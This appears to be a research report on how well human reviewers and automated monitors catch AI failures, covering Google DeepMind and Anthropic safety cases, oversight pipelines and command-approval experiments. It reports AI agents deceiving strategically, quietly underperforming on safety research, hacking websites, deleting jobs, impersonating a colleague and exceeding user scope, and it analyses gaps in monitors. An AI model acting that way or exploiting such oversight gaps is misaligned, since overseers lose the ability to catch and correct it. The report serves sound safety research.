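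The reviewers could not tell whether Google had used the safety case to decide on deploying Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model card, a public summary of the model and its safety tests, cites the case. But the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's protocols for severe risks, described its thresholds for misalignment as exploratory and "intended for illustration only". The reviewers applied the standards appropriate to a deployment decision. If the document was a research exercise, the missing description of the deployment and the missing risk target are much easier to excuse. The premise about human oversight would still need evidence, because the stealth threshold depends on it.

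### Later Google documents

Google DeepMind was using this argument in practice by November 2025. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) repeats that a model needs both basic situational awareness and top human-level stealth to cause severe harm through sabotage. Gemini 3 Pro solved three of 11 awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. External testers found that the model had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in limited circumstances. Google DeepMind concluded that this tendency was "very unlikely" to cause severe harm in the real world, because the model lacked sufficient stealth and awareness.

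So the company was now using the argument to judge deception that testers had observed, in a model it considered acceptable to deploy. "Very unlikely" is easier to defend than "could not", but the company put no probability on it. It also said it had no explicit criteria for accepting misalignment risk, because its approach to the problem was still exploratory.

Google DeepMind revised its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April 2026, ten days before the date on the external review. The framework sets a formal level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level if it can get around "basic oversight mechanisms" well enough that, without further safeguards, Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google then commits to periodically assessing the remaining risk, including risk from high-risk internal uses. If that risk is unacceptable,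 Google will add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

This improves on a one-off argument about employees. But Google reserves safety cases for more dangerous capabilities, so reaching the new level does not by itself require one. The rules for accepting risk refer to "an acceptable level" and set no catch rate for reviewers. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the definition of the new level as vague and says it is unclear which evaluations would decide whether a model has reached it. Whether a model has reached the level would depend partly on how good "basic" oversight is, much as the 2025 argument depended on "default" oversight.

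Google does not seem to have published a reply to the review. Its most recent account of these risks is in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which includes a broader assessment of loss of control and a separate section on that assessment's key assumptions.

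## What Anthropic's risk reports say about human review

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published much more than Google DeepMind about the people who check its AI. In a series of risk reports that began in 2025, it describes how employees review Claude's work inside the company and admits that some of this review is weak. It also lists circumstances in which its argument would no longer apply. But in describing the safeguards around Claude Opus 4.6, it gives tested detection rates for an automated monitor and none for the employees.

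### From the pilot to the first full report

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the first in the series, as practice for obligations that might arise under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks. They found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) based the pilot mostly on evidence up to 20 August and published it in October with an internal review and one by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

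Anthropic published two more reports in February 2026. The *Sabotage Risk Report* covers Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. The *Risk Report* (2026) covers the whole company and four kinds of catastrophic risk, with a section on sabotage based on the same argument. Both rate the risk of sabotage as "very low but not negligible".

That rating depends heavily on human review. At one extreme, Anthropic says, serious sabotage would be "very unlikely" if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people were heavily involved in reviewing what they did. At the other, it would be "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. The full report gives a 50% proportional increase in the likelihood of a global catastrophe as an example of a "very large increase", but it has no comparable figure for how much human review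 reduces the risk.

### Strong, moderate and weak

Anthropic divides sabotage into eight pathways, such as a model hiding security holes in the company's code. For each one it lists mitigating factors and grades them strong, moderate or weak, according to how much they add to its assurance that the pathway is not a major risk. A grade is therefore a kind of credit, but expressed in words. These are the grades for the two factors that appear in every pathway of the Opus 4.6 report's summary:

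| Pathway | Bad actions needed | Claude is unlikely to try | Monitoring and related safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately poor work across safety research | Many | Strong | Weak |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Few | Moderate | Moderate |
| Security holes left for future models | Few | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poisoned training data | Some | Strong | Moderate |
| Copying itself to outside servers | Few | Moderate | Moderate |
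| Running unmonitored inside Anthropic | Some | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotage at other AI developers | Varies | Moderate | Moderate |
| Sabotage of government decisions | Many | Strong | Weak |

Anthropic never grades monitoring as "strong". It puts more weight on evidence that Claude won't attempt sabotage, which it grades "strong" for three pathways and "weak" for none.

The monitoring column also combines automated monitors, code reviewers and employees who notice odd behaviour, so a reader can't tell how far a "moderate" grade would fall if the people missed everything. Anthropic does separately grade people's involvement in all critical safety research, which it calls a weak factor. It estimates that, because of this involvement, a model that selectively did poor work would be unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed to build an experiment or safeguard. It expects even this protection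 to weaken as research agents become more autonomous.

Grades like these can't be multiplied. Two independent moderate factors would together cut the risk a hundredfold if each cut it tenfold, but only fourfold if each halved it. Anthropic doesn't define "moderate" precisely enough to tell which estimate is closer.

The grades also don't account for dependence, which is probably considerable here. A model that was good at hiding its intentions would weaken both the evidence that it has no bad goals and the monitoring meant to catch it. Anthropic makes a similar point when it says that a substantial change to its findings on training, alignment, capabilities or safeguards could raise the risk substantially.

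An inspector can compare the process industry's figure of 0.1 for an operator's probability of failure with the operator's record in drills, but no test result could show that a reviewer isn't "moderate". Still, the 0.1 figure also has little evidence behind it, and a made-up number would be no better than Anthropic's "moderate".

### Who checks Claude's work

At the time of the Opus 4.6 report, people had to review code before it entered Anthropic's shared codebases. This requirement covered the large majority of nontrivial code used directly in model development or infrastructure, but only some research code. A Claude model also reviewed proposed changes but could not block them. Anthropic treats human review as a safeguard against several pathways to harm, but does not estimate how many bad changes reviewers would stop.

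Anthropic is much less confident about people who approve an agent's commands. Claude Code usually asks the user before it runs a command that isn't on the user's approved list, but Anthropic says this review "appears to be weak". It says this is likely because the overwhelming majority of reviews turn up nothing malicious, so users are not very cautious. That resembles the low-prevalence effect. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, described in the next section, measured how well this kind of review works.

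Many actions have no approval step. Most users let Claude Code change code and run simple commands, such as tests, without asking. Anthropic says employees still often skim or read the code and commands. But someone who reads a command after it has run can't stop it.

Anthropic expects informal monitoring by employees to be "especially effective" against targeted sabotage of research, because researchers usually work interactively with Claude on its most crucial tasks and can see what it does. In the same report, Anthropic says it made only a modest effort to evaluate how reliably people report bad behaviour, and isn't confident that it would hear about every important kind. Its expectation is therefore based on researchers being present, which is only weak evidence that they would notice a problem.

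Only the automated monitor in this system has a measured detection rate. In a pilot test, it flagged 91% of 187 synthetic records of subtle attacks, and 98% and 100% of the records in two smaller sets. It also caught all five real records that testers had altered to include bad behaviour. Catching all five is weak evidence of a high detection rate, since a monitor that catches only 60% of such records would do so about 8% of the time.

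The 91% is also not the share of attacks that would come to a person's attention. The monitor produced about 10,000 alerts a week. A second model filtered out common false alarms, a summarising tool condensed the rest, and a researcher reviewed the summaries and about 20 full records. Anthropic tested the monitor but not the filter or the whole chain from agent to researcher. The monitor also works after the event, so even a perfect researcher would detect failures too late to prevent them.

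### When a low catch rate might be enough

Anthropic argues that it doesn't need to detect most sabotage, because catching a handful of unambiguous attempts could lead it to withdraw the model, modify it heavily or monitor it much more closely. For targeted sabotage of research, it expects that catching "even a low percentage" of attempts would probably be enough, because staff would then search for the others and could reverse most of the harm if they were reasonably quick. It makes a similar argument about security holes in code.

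This is the reply suggested earlier on Google DeepMind's behalf, that catching a model once might suffice. How low the percentage can be depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt has the same chance of detection and the outcomes are independent, then

chance of detecting at least one attempt = 1 − (1 − detection rate)ⁿ

where *n* is the number of attempts.

| Detection rate | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
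|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 92% |
| 10% | 27% | 65% | 99% |
| 50% | 88% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

Anthropic classifies both of these pathways as low-frequency, meaning a few well-chosen actions could be enough. Even a poor reviewer would probably notice something in 50 attempts, but with three attempts, a 10% detection rate would leave a 73% chance that nobody notices any. Staff would need to detect 63% of attempts to have a 95% chance of spotting at least one of the three.

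Anthropic responds that Claude Opus 4.6 isn't reliable enough to succeed with so few attempts. The model would probably make visible mistakes or reveal what it was doing in its written reasoning, creating more chances to detect it. This argument is reasonable for an error-prone model, but it gets weaker as models become more capable.

The word "handful" also matters, because several detections are less likely than one. At a 10% detection rate, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one detection but only a 7% chance of at least three. The 7% figure is the relevant one if staff dismiss the first case as a bug and the second as a coincidence.

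The argument doesn't work where harm is hard to undo. Anthropic says that one successful launch of an unmonitored copy inside the company could have serious consequences, and it grades monitoring as weak for that pathway. Safety there depends on the catch rate for each attempt, as in the Google DeepMind example where reviewers needed to catch 99.99%.

### When the argument would lapse

Anthropic also lists findings that would call the Opus 4.6 case into doubt unless it investigated further. They include:

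- a new model trained with at least five times as many reinforcement-learning episodes as its predecessor;
- a score above 60% on SHADE-Arena, a test of a model's ability to carry out harmful tasks without detection;
- use of a new model in a setting where one of the pathways clearly applies but fewer than 25 technical staff have any meaningful visibility into its behaviour;
- a critical safety or security research function where models do all or nearly all of the important work, and no human experts routinely review it in enough depth "to spot serious issues sufficiently often".

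Publishing such a list is good practice, and a similar condition for human oversight would have made Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case easier to judge. But the conditions for models are more precise than those for people. Anyone can check whether a model scores above 60%. The figure of 25 staff is the number of people who could notice a problem, and the report doesn't state how likely they are to notice it. If each of the 25 independently had a 5% chance of noticing a particular problem, there would be a 72% chance that at least one of them would. If they all relied on the same summary and would all miss the same things, that chance would be 5%.

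The last condition also requires two problems to occur together. A research function where models do 70% of the important work and no expert looks closely at any of it would not clearly meet that condition.

"Sufficiently often" could mean very different catch rates. Suppose one piece of safety research in 100 has a serious flaw, and Anthropic is willing to rely on one flawed piece in 1,000. Experts who review everything would need to catch 90% of the flaws. If they reviewed only half of the work, chosen at random, even catching every flaw in that half would not be enough.

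If the experts only have to discover that the model produces serious flaws, they can catch a much smaller share of them. To have a 95% chance of noticing at least one of the first ten flaws, they would need to catch 26% of them. Over 50 flaws, they would need to catch only 6%. The discovery could come late, though, because ten flaws correspond to about 1,000 pieces of work. By then, at a 26% catch rate, the company would have relied on about seven flawed pieces.

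These lower figures also assume that experts look at all the work. If they closely examined only a random fifth of it, even perfect reviewers would have an 89% chance of noticing at least one of the first ten flaws. So "sufficiently often" could reasonably mean anything from 6% to more than 90%, depending on whether review is meant to stop each flaw or to alert people to a problem with the model. Anthropic would have to decide which purpose it means before anyone could test whether the condition holds.

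### METR's reviews and the Mythos Preview update

METR's (2026) review of the Opus 4.6 report sets out the four general claims on which Anthropic bases its case against sabotage. They are that the model's training is unlikely to produce dangerous goals, that tests found no sign of any, that the model could not hide such goals from the tests, and that its capabilities are limited. None of these claims is about how well people review the model's work, although the fourth is meant to support the argument that modest safeguards are adequate.

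METR openly criticized a different part of the full February report, on the risk that AI automates research and development. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR says the report does not adequately support its conclusion that this risk is very low. METR had access to non-public material. Its explanatory page (2026) says the updated review was meant to cover changes that Anthropic planned to make, so the criticism stood even with those changes in view.

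This is a criticism of the evidence, not a finding that the risk is high, and it doesn't concern reviewers directly. But experts stay involved in the work partly because models can't yet do it alone. If Anthropic's evidence about that limit is inadequate, it is harder to know how long the experts will stay involved.

Anthropic soon assessed a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated 7 April 2026. Three days later, the company amended the report to clarify that red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat a safeguard, had covered only one key component of the monitoring system. The correction is to Anthropic's credit, but it leaves the same gap as in February, because a result for one component can't give the catch rate of a whole chain that ends with a person.

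### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its second full risk report on 14 August, covering events up to 15 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. The yage.ai blog article *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic thought the evidence could still support "very low" but changed the rating mainly because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

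Anthropic had also become less sure of what its models can do. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes it as "less confident in this assessment" of an internal model than in earlier reports, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer register improvements. In February, Anthropic had often argued that simple monitoring would be enough because Claude's abilities were limited. As the evidence for those limits weakens, the argument has to rely more on human and automated checks.

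The August report's reasoning about detecting a few attempts has four steps. A misaligned model would probably act more than once, many of its actions would fall where monitors operate, Anthropic would probably detect at least one, and Anthropic would then probably limit the harm. "Probably" could mean an 80% chance or a 95% chance. If each step had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, all four would hold 41% of the time. At 95%, they would all hold 81% of the time.

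Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, doubts the last two steps. In his *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), he argues that staff would have to tell dangerous misalignment apart from the kinds they already see and tolerate. He also points to an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times. In three incidents they hacked real websites, and Anthropic noticed only in a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. This is a strong counterexample to the idea that somebody would notice, but it doesn't show how often such failures go unnoticed.

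Another incident tests the claim that researchers would notice a model holding back on safety research. According to the yage.ai article, Anthropic based this claim on researchers being actively engaged and sceptical of model output, and on serious delays being obvious at project level. In one experiment, several Claude agents worked on a safety research task and shared a notebook, while people mostly followed automated scores and summaries. One agent had misgivings about the task, decided only to polish existing methods and recorded this in the notebook. Others followed its example. The scores still looked normal, and three days passed before someone noticed the slow progress and read the notebook.

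The claim held up in a sense, because slow progress did alert a person, but only after three days, and the agents had left a written explanation. In February, Anthropic had argued that it could probably stop the spread of bad behaviour in time because most pathways to catastrophe take at least a few days to become irreversible. A three-day delay uses up much of that margin. The arrangement was also close to the one in Anthropic's lapse condition, with models doing most of the work and experts not reading it closely, although this was only one experiment, not a whole research function.

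Other failures never reached a reviewer. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an agent that deleted many jobs on a sensitive computing cluster, outside the company's monitoring. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent made a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm it.

For 11 months, Anthropic also ran contractors' conversations with Claude without the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. The setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the log of what they would have flagged, so none of the about 133 million exchanges reached human reviewers through that log. A later search found no sign of concerning misuse. The reviewers' catch rate made no difference while the fault lasted, because no failures reached them that way.

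By August, researchers were reading about 50 records a week from the monitoring system, up from about 20 in February. Mowshowitz reports that the filter that screens records before researchers see them cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases also discarded most of the real problems. When that happens, researchers will find less than half of the real problems the monitor flagged, even if they catch every one that reaches them.

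Mowshowitz also infers that people no longer do most of Anthropic's code reviews, because the report describes reviews by a Claude model. This inference may be premature, since the company used automated and human review together in February. But human reviewers are clearly under pressure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of merged code by May 2026. If people have stopped reviewing most changes, the credit given in February for mandatory human review no longer applies.

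Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an external review of the August report but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote. METR did look at part of the system. A staff member spent three weeks in February and March trying to defeat the monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has compared its monitor with its employees, but the result measures the monitor's performance, not the employees'. OpenAI reports that the monitor flags every record that employees had independently flagged. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* explains that this is not very informative if employees notice only the obvious cases. If there were 100 bad records, the monitor could flag everything the employees flagged, whether that was ten records or 90.

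OpenAI could learn more by reversing the comparison. It could take the problems that the monitor found and people later confirmed, and count how many of them employees had already reported. Even that would probably overstate the employees' catch rate, because it leaves out problems that both the employees and the monitor missed.

OpenAI's published comparison doesn't give a measured rate at which human reviewers catch AI failures. Neither does Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case or its *Frontier Safety Framework* of April 2026.

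## Approving the actions of AI agents

In August 2026, Anthropic published a measured catch rate for human approval of a coding agent's commands, a check its risk reports had already described as weak. Testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands they were shown. This is unusually direct evidence of how well human reviewers catch AI failures, but Anthropic published it in a product announcement, not a risk report, to explain why software should take over the approvals.

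### How an agent asks for permission

At each step, a coding agent's language model proposes an action, such as reading a file, changing code or running a command, and the software around the model decides whether the action needs permission. In Claude Code's manual mode, the software first compares the action with rules the user has set. An allow rule lets the action run without a prompt, while a deny rule blocks it. According to Anthropic's documentation, deny rules apply in every mode, even the one that skips permission checks. If no rule covers a command, the agent stops and prompts the user, who can approve the command, approve it and choose not to see such prompts again, or reject it.

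Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asks for approval less often because it works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit a set folder and run local commands without asking. It requests approval to go outside the sandbox, for instance to use the network. According to OpenAI's documentation, either a person or a separate reviewer agent can then decide.

A person asked to approve an AI agent's command has to judge what it would do and whether it is part of what they asked for. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about these decisions. Practitioners mostly understood an agent through what they could see, such as its output and file changes, and were less sure what it did out of sight. They considered the risk and scope of an action, whether it fitted the task, and where the agent was running.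 How closely they checked also depended on trust and time pressure.

A single command may reveal very little about whether the task is going wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent that had to get a file location from a colleague, Alex Turner, through a company chat. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then waited for 81 turns. The renaming and the message were the only two of its 98 actions that changed anything outside the agent. No one was approving actions in that run, but a reviewer would have needed to object to one of those two among dozens of harmless ones.

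### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor for what it presented as a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

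The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 11.6% to 15.8%, so the rate isn't low just because the sample was small. The interval doesn't show whether the rate applies to other people and other commands.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic says that developers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day from permission prompts, so 5% may be closer to what a heavy user catches later in the day. If a system fails once in 100 actions, a reviewer who catches 5% of the failures would reduce that only to about once in 105. Some of the drop might have occurred because the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who approve quickly. Anthropic doesn't give the number of testers in each group, but a later section discusses other evidence that detection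 falls over a session.

The article also doesn't report how often the testers rejected ordinary commands. Claude Code users in general reject 3% of prompts. If the testers rejected ordinary commands at the same rate, they were about four and a half times as likely to reject a dangerous command as an ordinary one. In that case, they were paying some attention, but far too little for a safety argument to depend on.

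### What people caught that the classifier missed

Anthropic ran the experiment to compare people with *auto mode*, a setting in which a language model classifier takes over most approvals. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, and it is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, and its block rate did not fall as sessions got longer.

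The classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved, and people blocked six that the classifier allowed. The other counts follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic doesn't calculate how much the two checks depend on each other, but the table has the numbers needed to do so. If the checks missed commands independently, testers would have caught about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They caught six, or about 5%. The sample is small, so the 95% interval for that rate is wide, roughly 2% to 11%. But if the checks were independent, testers would catch six or fewer less than 1% of the time.

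This would fall between "high" and "complete" on THERP's scale of dependence. The weight on certain failure is about 62%, compared with 50% for high dependence. The interval runs from about 20% to 82%, entirely above the 14% for moderate dependence.

This estimate is rough. Anthropic doesn't say how many different dangerous commands it used. If the testers saw the same few dozen, most of the 116 misses could come from two or three commands that looked harmless to both people and software, and the uncertainty would be larger. The testers also judged the commands without the classifier's help, and people might look less carefully at a command if they know software has already passed it.

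Dependence between the two checks also matters less here than the testers' low catch rate. Suppose an agent proposes a dangerous command once in 100 actions, and those commands are like the ones in the experiment. The classifier alone would let a dangerous command through about once in 908 actions. If a tester checked everything the classifier allowed, that would fall to once in 957 actions, or once in 1,050 if the two checks were independent. An operator in the tester's place who met the process industry's usual standard of missing one failure in ten would reduce it to about once in 9,080.

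In Claude Code's auto mode, commands that the classifier allows run without human review, so people can't stop a harmful command that the classifier misses before it runs. They do see some of the commands it blocks, because the agent may ask them for approval, and Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. They can then approve a command that the classifier was right to block.

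### Approval in everyday use

Claude Code users approve almost every prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an approval rate of 93%, and its August article gives 97%. The rejection rate therefore fell from 7% to 3%, which might mean that users were paying less attention or that the agent was proposing fewer bad commands.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they examine plans more closely than commands. That seems plausible, since users can check a plan against what they wanted more easily than they can check a line of shell code. But people also reject plans because they prefer a different approach or have changed their minds, so the 39% doesn't measure what share of bad plans they catch.

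Many commands run without an approval prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. About 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts a programming language such as Python. The second rule is hardly narrower, because a Python program can also delete files or send data. The share of users with allow rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

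These habits reduce the share of failures that a person sees. If a quarter of an agent's dangerous commands came up in sessions without checks, a reviewer who caught 13.6% of the rest would stop about 10% of all the dangerous commands. Allow rules would reduce that further. Salerno and colleagues advise makers of permission systems not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may only reflect fatigue. A permanent allow rule treats them that way if the user wrote it to stop the prompts.

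In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked 203 developers who use coding agents how often they approved seven types of action without close review (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). About 64% said they often did so for at least one type. The share for individual types ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

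Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident involving agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who didn't. This association remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions.

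Developers who inspected the line-by-line changes to the code were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without checking them, including destructive commands and access to secrets. These findings are self-reported, and Wu and colleagues did not design the sample to be representative. The data can show that people skip the check, but not how many dangerous actions they approve as a result.

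*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that if the approvals are a formality, an agent described as supervised is in practice more autonomous than its configuration or the company's policy specifies.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use, and auto mode again performed better. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 was a reversible change to local files, 7 was damage such as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company.

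Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested. Anthropic says the rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level it tested.

These percentages are shares of *flagged* sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. If those systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, mostly for minor problems, serious harm would be equally common in the two modes across all sessions, despite the 6.3% and 2.4% in the flagged samples. Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged each kind of session, or how many sessions it graded.

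Users also chose their own mode, so people doing riskier work may have kept manual approval on, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The article doesn't say whether, in the manual sessions, a person saw each harmful action or an allow rule let it through. The comparison is useful because it involves real work and real harm, unlike the experiment, but it can't give a catch rate. It supports Anthropic's claim that auto mode is no more dangerous than typical manual use better than it supports the claim that auto mode causes fewer harmful actions.

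### Another experiment, with a catch rate near 60%

In an independent experiment from the same month, people caught far more. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited people with no professional software background to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

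The 34 participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions, while 94.1% of the requested ones went ahead. One of the seven unrequested actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 approved and many people might consider helpful. Excluding that call, participants blocked about 68% of the unrequested actions.

Several differences from Anthropic's study could explain the gap. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study were bad, whereas Anthropic's had a single dangerous command in a whole session. Yan's study also had only 18 prompts, too few to cause much fatigue. The prompts described each action in plain language, with the amount or recipient, whereas a coding agent shows a command that the user has to interpret. Participants had also judged examples of spending, sending, deleting and reading private data before they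 started, which may have made them more alert. Yan's results therefore probably show what people can do under favourable conditions, while Anthropic's are closer to ordinary work with a coding agent.

Even the favourable result is well below the 90% that a process plant can usually claim for a trained operator. With the system that fails once in 100 actions, a reviewer who caught 59.6% of its failures would miss one failure in about every 248 actions.

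Yan also tested two ways of asking people less often. In one group of 44, a model allowed eight routine actions without asking and sent the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant. The prompts used the same neutral descriptions as before and did not recommend a decision. People in this group blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, so there was no sign that removing routine prompts made them more careful. A third group, of 35 people, wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions that those rules sent to them. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions.

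Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control. Users' sense of control over an agent is evidently a poor guide to how many of its failures they stop.

### How far the 13.6% applies

Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish a low number. The article announced that auto mode would become the default and promoted the longer uninterrupted runs and higher output that auto mode allows. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that people asked to click "OK" every few steps will stop checking. But he points out that the classifier would have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

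The testers' situation could have biased the result in either direction. They had no code or data of their own to lose, and they knew less about the project than a developer would, so they may not have recognized a strange command. On the other hand, they knew that someone was evaluating them, and the planted commands were more clearly dangerous than real failures often are.

Each tester got only one planted command, so the experiment can't show how much testers differ. Perhaps every tester would catch about one dangerous command in seven, or a seventh of them would catch nearly all and the rest nearly none. A deployer could look for good reviewers in the second case but would have to redesign the job in the first. Planting several commands per tester would have settled this, although testers might have noticed the pattern.

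A catch rate can depend heavily on which failures are in the test. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company, but 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee authorised. The second rate is based on only about nine misses, so the true value could be from about 9% to 30%.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far, compared with Anthropic's figure of 17%. More than a third of all the actions were of a kind that the classifier doesn't check. Among the actions it did check, it missed 70.3% of those that went too far and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji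 and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's figure to the different workload and don't treat it as a contradiction. They tested a version that Anthropic has since improved, and they did not test people on the same tasks.

Software reviewers can miss anywhere from 6% to 81% of failures depending on the test, even though they don't get tired, so one experiment with clearly dangerous commands can't establish a general catch rate for people either. But the experiment does put the burden of proof on anyone who assumes a high rate. A safety case that credits command approval with stopping 90% of failures would need evidence from the system's own users, because the best available measurement for coding agents is below 15%.

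### Keeping a person for high-stakes changes

Anthropic still recommends that users personally review any high-stakes changes Claude makes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business runs on. The earlier article says that auto mode "is not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of such changes, and that switching to it is arguably a step backwards for people who check every action carefully.

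This advice can be consistent with a 13.6% catch rate if carefully reviewing a few important commands differs from clicking through hundreds of routine ones. The 52 real cases suggest why a person might do better. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent might overwrite the code's shared history. The classifier has to infer whether the user meant that, which the user already knows. Testers working in somebody else's project would have had much less of this advantage.

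Some of Anthropic's customers already automate approval of routine actions and have a person check the sensitive ones. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who describes leaving auto mode and checking each action by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. Before auto mode existed, an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, built a system that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person. Anthropic selected these accounts for its own blog, and they don't include catch rates.

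Wu and colleagues' survey gives some reason to doubt that people take more care when more is at stake. Sixty-five respondents worked on safety-critical systems, which could injure people or disrupt operations if they failed. For six of the seven types of action, this group reported skipping close review more often than the other respondents did. They may still slow down for the few commands they consider dangerous. But Anthropic's advice depends on the catch rate for careful review of high-stakes changes, which it has not published.

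Fewer people now approve commands at all. Claude Code's auto mode became the default on most individual and team plans in August, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says it has been the built-in starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default.

### Other agents in use

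OpenAI has made the same change without publishing a human catch rate. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions by Codex inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the other 720 would have interrupted a person in manual mode. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the 720 and denied seven. After the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

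The reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. In a separate test, it approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved during real internal use. The second figure shows that the reviewer rarely blocks what users allow, but some of those users may have approved things they shouldn't have. Trębacz and colleagues say that people approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, because they are tired or lack expertise. They also found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python".

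Organisations outside software development were relying heavily on human checks of AI agents in 2025. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the people behind 86 agent systems in use or on trial between April and November of that year, in fields including finance, technology and corporate services. According to the paper, 74% of the agents depend primarily on human evaluation, and 68% take at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

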